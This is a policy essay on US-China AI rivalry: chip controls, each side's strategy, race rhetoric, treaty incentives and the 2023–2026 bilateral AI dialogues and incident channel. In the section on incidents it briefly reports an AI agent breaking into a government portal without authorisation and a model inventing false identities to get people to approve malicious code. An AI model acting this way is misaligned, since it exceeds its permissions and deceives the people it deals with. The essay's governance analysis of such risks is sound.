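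The framework convention and the ban offer different benefits. The UNCPGA panel promises a fair share of what AGI produces, which gives poorer countries a reason to join but assumes that somebody builds it. MIRI's ban can offer only existing AI and safe, narrow uses, such as medical diagnosis. A joint project is another way to share the gains, and Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a plain-English draft treaty for one. Scholefield and colleagues would apply their audits to such a project too, since a model can be dangerous whoever builds it.

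The cartel requires the least, so it may be the easiest to start. Companies could gain access to government buyers, and no state would have to stop developing anything. But marking military systems would not address the danger that worries Glenn most, a civilian AGI escaping its developers' control. The scheme would also depend on armed forces leaving the marks on systems they would rather hide.

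### Everyone, two countries or a club

A universal treaty makes most sense if the danger can come from anywhere. James Fearon, in the RAND and Perry World House collection, argues that AGI won't overturn nuclear deterrence between great powers. He is more worried that it could help small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. If so, a data centre in any country could become a threat, and a deal between Washington and Beijing would not cover it. A universal treaty also gives a say to countries that would suffer from an AGI disaster but had no part in building the system.

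A negotiation among 193 governments, however, would involve 193 sets of priorities. Judging by Bengio's remarks about the scientific panel, many delegates might reasonably care more about inequality or access to AI than about loss of control, and want a treaty that reflected this. The result could be a convention that almost every country joins but that barely restricts the leading developers. A narrower subject might help. Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that Nobel laureates and other experts meeting in Rome in July 2026 called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear weapons operations. Such a treaty would leave most of AGI unregulated.

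A deal between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers, and only two governments would have to agree to it. MIRI's researchers estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused and nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but they are a good reason to start with two countries and then bring in others.

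But worries about relative gains are strongest in a deal between two rivals, and either could end it by leaving. MIRI's researchers also acknowledged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to stop. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, thinks the riskiest period is the one before AGI arrives, when each side has to guess what the other can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer than delay. By this reasoning, a long pause with poor inspections could be worse than no pause. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that racing leads developers to neglect safety and security. His case seems stronger, because countries in a hurry to win have little reason to be open.

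A club of willing states could begin without waiting for Washington or Beijing, and trade rules like those Trager and colleagues propose would give outsiders a reason to join. The European Union already bars AI systems, including foreign ones, from its market if they break its rules. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also have leverage through the chip supply. But most of these governments rely on American military protection, so they are unlikely to use that leverage against American companies. If they used it only against Chinese ones, Beijing would see the club as part of the rivalry. Unless both countries join, the club can develop standards and test inspection methods, but it can't do much to slow the race.

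The Non-Proliferation Treaty combined two of these routes, since the superpowers wrote most of it and the Assembly amended and endorsed it. The same order looks best for AGI, because no route can bind the leading developers unless Washington and Beijing agree. MIRI suggests that the two governments first jointly promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and that each start tracking its own chips. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and give each other advance notice of major training runs before negotiating any limits. These early steps would be useful even if the two countries never agreed on the rest.

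## How the United States and China each pursue AI

A treaty would have to suit two governments that already have AI strategies. Their unilateral actions are probably better evidence of what they believe than their promises at summits. American leaders regularly call AI a race that one country will win, and since 2022 they have tried to keep the best AI chips out of China. Chinese policy puts more weight on using AI throughout the economy, although several Chinese companies openly want to build AGI. Neither government acts quite as if it were sure that the first country to reach AGI would win everything.

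### American chip controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the machinery for making them. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, the technology analyst Paul Triolo traces the policy to researchers who worried about misuse of AI and suggested that governments could control it by controlling hardware. He argues that American officials turned this general worry into a plan to slow down China. Later rules covered more chips, more tools and more Chinese firms. In January 2025 the administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to much of the world to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries.

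The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened controls on chip exports to China. In April 2025 it blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip weak enough to satisfy the earlier rules. In May it said it would scrap the Diffusion Rule, and by December it was willing to let Nvidia sell China the much stronger H200 under certain conditions.

On 16 November 2026, as Trump set off for Asia to meet Xi Jinping, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again. Chinese companies that can't buy chips can still rent time on them abroad, for instance in Malaysia. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires data centres anywhere in the world to get an American licence before using advanced American chips to supply a "significant volume" of computing power to a Chinese company. Those already doing so have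 90 days to get one. Exporters also need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting rules. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

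The rule's stated purpose is to stop Chinese companies from using American chips to train advanced models, which they might use for weapons, hacking or disinformation. But it exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts, because officials don't consider these a security threat. So even the toughest American policy doesn't treat every Chinese gain as an American loss. This fits Robert Powell's view, in the debate on relative gains, that states mind a rival's progress when the rival could use it to attack them.

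The rule is hard to explain as part of one consistent strategy. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a Commerce Department "scrambling" to look tough after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling, and notes that Trump often threatens Beijing over technology before meeting Xi. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which relays CNN's reporting, describes a split within the administration, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent challenging Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the Situation Room earlier that month. The bureau's own announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The rule could therefore be a long-term strategy, a response to embarrassment at home, or something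 to trade away in Shenzhen. If it was meant to be traded away, American officials value some other things more than keeping the best chips from China.

Other American measures have directly affected safety work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke point out in The Wire China that the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist, and that the international network of government AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions. A convention would need researchers at institutions like these to work together.

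### What American leaders mean by winning

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", as quoted in *Against racing to AGI*. In July 2026 Trump told reporters that whoever wins "is probably going to win, period", according to Greminger's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", in a clip played in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*. After the November rule came out, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, called China "our foremost enemy" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Democrats use similar language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes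 Senator Maria Cantwell as wanting "to win against China".

These statements sound zero-sum, but they rarely specify what the winner would gain. If the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive military advantage, only one can win, and agreeing to a limit might mean giving up the contest. If the countries are competing for market share, two companies can both grow rich in the same market, and a country that falls behind one year can recover the next. A government that wants market share could accept a limit on the most dangerous systems, provided that it applied to every country's companies.

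American conduct fits the contest for markets better. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, but the Trump administration has not publicly set one up. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found the administration more sceptical about AGI than Biden's and more interested in having the world use American technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites sales of H200 chips to China as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing. Early in 2025 the government also set out to dismiss all its employees on probation, who included most of the federal staff working on AI. A government in an all-out race for AGI would be unlikely to sell powerful chips to its only serious rival and dismiss its own experts.

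The language still has effects at home. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes how politicians and companies cite the Chinese threat to argue against regulating AI, which they claim would slow America down. Politicians can use this argument without believing in a single winner, but each repetition makes a treaty harder to defend later, because the public will have heard for years that slowing down means losing.

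### What China's policies aim for

In 2017 China's government set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Officials at the time cared mostly about narrow uses such as facial recognition, self-driving cars and factory automation, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an imaginary debate from April 2025 between someone who thinks China is racing to AGI and someone who doubts it.

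"AI Plus", a policy of adding AI to existing industries and services, has the same practical emphasis. It does not directly mention AGI, according to a newsletter reposted on Personal Learnings. China's latest five-year plan, released in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times and devotes a chapter to computing power. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the goal as integrating AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. This would help China cope with a shrinking and ageing population, because factories and hospitals will need machines to do work for which there are too few people.

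China also wants other countries to use its systems. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) argues that Beijing expects to gain influence by making AI that is cheap and easy to export. Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. An American export ban on chips can't easily stop a business in Brazil from using these models.

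China is still competing hard. It has put $47 billion into the third round of a state fund for its chip industry, partly to escape American controls. It dominates the refining of 19 of the 20 minerals that the International Energy Agency tracks, and VandeHei reports that it restricts exports of half of them. In 2025 it retaliated against American chip controls with bans on critical minerals. When the November 2026 rule came out, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of abusing the idea of national security, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) noted that a deadline on a minerals deal was then approaching. Each government therefore controls something that the other's AI industry needs.

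Beijing's plans for international rules also combine cooperation with competition. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a global AI governance plan that called for international solidarity, AI that people can control, and shared technical standards. He also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China offered to host in Shanghai. Such a body could help other countries, but it would also benefit China, since technical standards written in Shanghai would probably suit Chinese products. The proposal is no more cynical than the American policy of spreading American technology. It may also be good for a treaty, because a government that wants to lead an institution has a reason to make it succeed. American officials, however, might see it as an attempt to take control of the rules.

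### Whether China is racing toward AGI

Ó hÉigeartaigh has made the best-known case that the US-China race for AI dominance is largely rhetorical. In a paper quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that the story of the race began as a fiction and in important ways remains one. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he finds that almost everyone who promotes the strong version of the story is in the West. Many of them gain from it through investment or lighter regulation. He sees the real race to AGI as mainly between American companies.

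Much of the dispute is about the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". In the spring of 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, stressed the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. A couple of months later the party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, explained that the phrase meant AI that can do many kinds of task, as opposed to specialised AI. The industry ministry then included the term, along with humanoid robots and the metaverse, in a funding round with targets of just 1,024 chips per data centre. By early 2025, American companies were building clusters of 100,000 chips. Chinese leaders would probably have set a higher target if they had thought they were about to win or lose control of the world.

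Chinese executives are often much more ambitious than their government:

- Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said "Our destination is AGI."
- Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years.
- Eddie Wu of Alibaba called it the company's "ultimate goal" and pointed out that wages make up half of the world's economic output.
- Robin Li of Baidu disagreed, saying that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there.

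In January 2026, Tsinghua University and the developer Zhipu held a conference in Beijing called AGI-Next. The speakers included senior figures from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). But the use of the term "AGI" doesn't prove much by itself. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai whose owners joke that it is all about bubbles, and suggests first asking what people mean by "AGI" and whom they mean by "China".

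ChinaTalk also saw signs of a smaller Chinese effort in the spending figures. Alibaba had promised about $52 billion for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or roughly $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon spent $77.8 billion in 2024. The Bank of China's $140 billion AI programme covered five years and included robots, drones and new materials. ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had won the debate, but warned that this could change if the state began to concentrate money and chips.

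Other writers see a real strategic contest. VandeHei thinks both governments believe that the country with the most powerful AI will set the world's standards and win the coming decades. Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* in February 2025 that AI was the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". Chinese leaders also have a reason to hide any race, since admitting it would encourage tighter chip controls. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's promise that China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition" may be sincere, but he would have made it even if China were racing.

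The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that the two countries are rivals in AI, and mainly argue that Beijing has not made AGI a national goal. The policy texts support them on this, and the fight over chips and minerals shows that the wider rivalry is real. But the texts can't show how long the difference in goals will last. Triolo, who also rejects the race story, warns that it is becoming self-fulfilling, because Chinese officials now know that Americans expect the first country with AGI to have a decisive advantage. They might start racing simply because they believe the Americans are.

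A Chinese company could build AGI even if China's government did not want it. The intentions of DeepSeek and Alibaba matter to a convention mostly because Beijing would have to restrain them. Beijing should give up less by doing so if its main aim is wide use of AI, but that same aim would probably lead Chinese negotiators to resist any limit that made ordinary AI scarcer or more expensive.

### The gap in late 2026

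Chinese models are close behind the best American ones. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence report that put the performance gap at about 3%, down from 15% early in the year and 9% in May. In the same article, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University estimates that China is two to three months behind. VandeHei reports that most American experts say about half a year, but adds that nobody can measure the lag reliably and that every new model changes the estimates. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so the true gap is larger if American companies are keeping better ones to themselves.

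The gap in computing power is much wider. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that took a month on all of Colossus 2 would take more than 14 months at Horinger. Epoch blames a shortage of chips, since Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia and its best ones use more energy for the same work. (The estimate compares two sites and doesn't measure each country's total.)

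| | Who is ahead | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Best models | United States | By two to three months (Zhang) or about six (VandeHei) |
| Largest data centres | United States | Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity |
| AI chips | United States | Nvidia's are better, and it makes many more |
| New power stations | China | Almost six times as much new capacity expected over five years |
| Refining of key minerals | China | First in 19 of 20 |
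| Industrial robots | China | More than half of those installed worldwide in 2024 |
| Cheap models for developers | China | Five of the six most popular on the marketplace OpenRouter in September 2026 |

Chinese models are close to American ones despite China's much smaller supply of computing power, partly because better training methods reduce the amount needed, as Anthropic's December disclosure about its own models suggests. Chip controls seem to have limited the size of Chinese data centres much more than the quality of Chinese models. The controls could matter more if progress starts to depend on running millions of AI agents at once, since each agent needs chips.

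*China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen, 2026) reports experts' view that China was already ahead in everyday use of AI in June. A country can therefore lead in one AI race while trailing in another, and each government has some reason to think its position will improve with time.

### How a lead affects the case for a treaty

Suppose, using invented numbers, that winning a race to AGI is worth 10 to either country, losing is worth 0, and a treaty is worth 4 to each. Racing also carries a 15% risk of a disaster that would subtract 20 from each country's total, or 3 on average. If both have an equal chance of winning, racing is worth 5 − 3 = 2 to each, so both prefer the treaty. If one country has an 80% chance, racing is worth 8 − 3 = 5 to the leader and 2 − 3 = −1 to the follower, so the leader would refuse the treaty even though the follower would sign. With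 these values, a country turns down the treaty once it thinks its chance of winning is above 70%.

A different treaty, worth 5.5 to the leader and 2.5 to the follower, might still satisfy both, since each would do better than by racing. But the follower is likely to distrust terms that favour the leader. Chinese officials would have good reason to ask whether a freeze on computing power was meant to improve safety or to keep China in second place, especially if it was proposed in the same week as new chip controls.

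If American officials think chip controls raise their chance of winning from 65% to 80%, they no longer need the treaty. But Washington could also offer to relax the controls in return for limits that inspectors can check, and China could make a similar offer with minerals. Such a trade would work only if officials were willing to give up the controls, and Moolenaar's remark that the best chips "are simply not for sale" suggests that Congress would object.

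A shrinking lead should make the United States more interested in a deal, since its chance of winning would fall towards 50%. It could equally persuade Congress that it needs to tighten the controls. China may prefer to wait, because it can expect better terms next year if the gap keeps closing.

Some Americans argue that a lead in AI makes safety easier. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a country well ahead could "cash in" part of its lead by using the time to work on safety. This is true in principle, but the country would have to know how far ahead it is and be willing to give up some of its lead.

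### Pressure on Washington to slow down

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development done by AI itself. In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. This was a big change for some of them. In 2025 Triolo had described Amodei as a staunch supporter of beating China to AGI.

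The industry wasn't united. In August Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had written in favour of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Companies that want to slow down together also risk being sued. In September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that statements by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. A law or treaty that required restraint would protect companies better than a voluntary promise.

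In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves. The charge has some basis, since large companies can afford outside testing and paperwork that might ruin a small one. It is less convincing against the July letter, because an ordinary employee has little to gain from keeping out new competitors. Even if Amodei's motives are selfish, the rules wouldn't necessarily be bad.

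If China is six months behind, a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a third and a half of the American lead. If Zhang is right that the lag is two to three months, a single wait could use up all of it. Amodei's plan is therefore much easier to defend in Washington if China waits too.

Trump's position has shifted back and forth. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence. In early November he told Reuters and others that he didn't mind guardrails if they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that his government opposes "any form of robust regulation". Public pressure seems to have changed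 how he talks about the danger more than what he is willing to do about it. But unlike a purely American law, a joint agreement with China could meet his condition that guardrails not leave the United States far behind.

### Debate inside China

Chinese officials also worry about AI, though often about different risks. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads China's main spy agency, warned publicly that AI could spread hostile opinion and threaten the country's political system. But in February 2025 Chinese researchers, with government support, launched an AI safety association that proposed international cooperation, and in July 2026 Xi called for measures to prevent AI risks. ChinaTalk's debate also mentions prominent Chinese thinkers who have warned that AGI could threaten human survival. VandeHei's conclusion that the regime worries most about AI turning against it, and little about rogue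 AI, therefore seems too strong.

There seems to be no public Chinese counterpart to the July letter. This might mean that engineers at DeepSeek and Alibaba are less worried, or that they think it unwise to organise an appeal to their government. One reader of ChinaTalk's debate, who had taken part in unofficial talks on AI, commented that the Chinese side seemed to include more AGI sceptics than believers. Sceptics have no reason to race for AGI, but they also have little reason to push for a treaty on it.

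Chinese state media print criticism of zero-sum thinking. In April 2026 a China Daily article, republished by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, urged the two countries to agree on common safety standards. Its main sources were a Silicon Valley entrepreneur and researchers writing for the Brookings Institution in Washington, who thought neither country was likely to gain a decisive edge. The article shows what Beijing likes foreigners to hear, but it is weak evidence of what Chinese officials debate among themselves.

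China's government has more power than Washington to slow its companies down. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot ERNIE in March 2023 but had to wait months for regulators to finish their rules and approve a public launch. Officials delayed a leading product despite worldwide excitement about ChatGPT, mainly to control ERNIE's output. They could delay a dangerous model in the same way without persuading a legislature or winning a lawsuit, but foreign governments would find it hard to tell whether they had done so.

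## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

The American and Chinese governments have talked about AI on and off since November 2023. They have agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. None of this limits what either country may build, and the two governments have not put in writing everything that officials have described on television.

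| Meeting | In writing | Only spoken | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, November 2023 | A plan for an AI dialogue | Nothing specific | Talks six months later |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Separate statements, no joint text; the American one complained of Chinese misuse of AI | Nothing specific | A promised second round that never met |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing specific | No published rules or checks |
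| Beijing, May 2026 | China's announcement of a new dialogue | A "protocol" to keep AI models from non-state actors | Talks in September |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel; Trump's post about leaving AI "exactly where it is" | Bessent's proposal to report incidents that affect national security | No published definition of an incident |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xi's call for AI to stay under human control | "Minimum guardrails"; humans in military decisions | Another summit due in Miami in mid-December |

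### The first attempt

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on AI on 15 November 2023 at Filoli, an estate near San Francisco. The Chinese commentary *中美人工智能对话可以谈些什么*, published in translation by CSIS, expressed hope that the dialogue would ease the two countries' digital competition. But the leaders hadn't settled what the talks would cover. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* pointed out that "AI" in such talks could mean anything from face-swapping apps to "a potential robot apocalypse".

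The American and Chinese delegations that met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 seem to have had different aims. Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The Americans wanted to manage security risks, while the Chinese saw the talks more as a way to stabilize the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. An article in Project Syndicate reports that American officials raised concerns only about China's misuse of AI. China's foreign ministry called the exchange "in-depth, professional and constructive" (Zhang 2024, *Beijing, Washington take steps to raise awareness on AI*), but the meeting produced no joint statement or project.

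That August, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing, and the two sides agreed to hold another round of talks (Geopolitechs, *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*). That round never took place, and the channel lapsed after Trump took office. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the lapse mainly to how the channel was staffed. The American leads came from the National Security Council and the State Department, where a new president replaces most of the senior officials.

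The one firm result came outside the dialogue, when Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts. In mid-2026, Asia Society still considered it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

The Lima statement was easy for both sides to accept, since neither wanted to let a machine start a nuclear war. Under the statement, AI could still read the radar data, judge whether an attack was under way and recommend a response, and a president with a few minutes to decide might simply accept the recommendation. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and proposes that the two countries find red lines both can accept, but neither government has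 published any.

### What unofficial talks can do

Scholars and former officials kept meeting while official talks started and stopped. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes one series of talks on AI in national security, funded by two private foundations and held regularly in neutral countries through two American administrations and a pandemic. Participants tried to understand how each side decides to use AI in military systems and whether both could accept common limits.

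AI scientists have held their own meetings. In Beijing in March 2024, a group that included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin endorsed a set of red lines, including a ban on AI systems copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and a ban on their helping to design weapons of mass destruction. These red lines are much closer to what Glenn wants than anything in the official record.

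People in such talks can test ideas that a diplomat couldn't raise without instructions, but they can't commit their governments to anything. Their influence is hard to trace, but the best sign of it may be that the official agenda of 2026 closely resembles what experts had asked for. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in the newsletter article *China US launch AI dialogue* called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggested technical exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises, shared terms and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Within months the two governments had agreed to the incident channel, and American officials were talking about exchanging testing methods. Officials on both sides may have come up with these ideas themselves, however.

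### How the talks restarted

The Trump administration at first had little interest in reviving the dialogue. That changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the two sides quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. On 19 May China's foreign ministry announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

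The two sides again described it differently. According to Malay Mail (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Chinese ministry talked about promoting AI's development and improving its governance. Both governments can easily agree to keep hackers and terrorists away from the best models, because neither has to give up anything it wants for itself.

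In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called it "remarkable" that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without formal talks, given how fast the technology was advancing. Expectations for the first meeting were low. Paul Triolo thought the negotiators might agree on basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

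Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led that meeting in New York in September. It was part of the eighth round of US-China trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Both men are far more senior than the officials who went to Geneva, and the trade talks are held regularly, so the new dialogue may be more durable than the old one. But trade negotiators don't normally assess AI models, and when AI safety is on the same agenda as tariffs and soybeans, either government could trade a safety agreement for concessions on those issues.

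### Two texts from one summit

Xi then went to Washington. On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Hours later, Xi stood beside him and called for AI that is always under human control. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) contrasts Trump's public position with the private talks, in which his Treasury secretary had just proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security.

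The next night the White House issued a fact sheet, and the Chinese government then published its own list of results. The passages on AI are only a few lines long. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents them side by side, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) has the full Chinese list.

| | White House | China |
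|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| The term itself | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention |

Trump dislikes the name "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" instead. He used the new term at the UN that month, and his officials now apply it to all AI. The White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to the term, but Chinese officials still say "AI".

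The difference probably doesn't affect the talks, since both delegations know what they are discussing, but it could cause trouble in a treaty. A ban on superintelligence in the researchers' sense would leave nearly all of today's systems legal, while a ban in the American sense would include chatbots. The phrase "super intelligence dialogue" could also easily lead readers to conclude that Washington and Beijing are negotiating about the danger that worries Glenn most, which nothing in either text supports.

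The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). When a reporter asked whether the bilateral dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, China's foreign ministry spokesman said the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

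### Which incidents would count

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), by 17 November, two days before the next summit, neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

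Two cases from earlier in 2026 show how hard it is to decide which incidents the channel should cover. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without authorisation. In August news came out that an Anthropic model had invented false identities and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code. Neither case involved China, but Beijing might well want to know about both, because an agent that breaks into an Australian system by itself could break into a Chinese one next. The channel would miss these warnings if it covered only direct threats to the other country's security, but covering every agent that misbehaves would produce so many alerts that officials would soon stop reading them.

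According to *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a useful system would require the two governments to agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures, and consult after an incident to review it. So far they have publicly agreed that there should be a channel, which is only part of setting notification procedures.

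### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had a strong interest in the subject and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) quotes him as calling them "joint guardrails". He also spoke out against strong regulation the same day.

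The Chinese account doesn't mention guardrails. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's own view, but uses the words "the two sides agreed" for a plan to improve relations generally, so their absence from the sentence on AI is probably deliberate.

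Bessent gave a third version on CNBC the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he described it as an agreement that neither side would launch a "major military operation" without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

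These rules differ in scope. A drone that picks and attacks a single truck by itself would break a rule covering every military decision, but it would probably be legal under a rule covering only major operations. "Involved" is weaker than the Lima statement's "control", since an officer who switches on a system and walks away has been involved but isn't in control of it. But Bessent's rule would cover much more than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

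Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement. Xi may have agreed but preferred to keep it private, or he may have repeated his general position on human control, which Bessent took as a specific promise. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how the understanding would work. It therefore gives neither army any rules to follow yet.

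It's also unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). As of early December, neither government appears to have announced a separate session or published results from one. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the November round. The joint trade board, also set up in 2026, held its first meeting on 13 November and was already working through lists of products for tariff cuts.

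### What a hotline does

Journalists have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. That link was a response to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters. In June 1963 Washington and Moscow signed a memorandum to set up a direct line, which opened at the end of August. Despite its nickname, the line used teleprinters, so that each leader could write in his own language and translators had time to be accurate.

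The hotline let one side offer an innocent explanation before the other reacted. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and American aircraft took off towards it. Soviet warships were in the same waters, so President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the planes were going and why.

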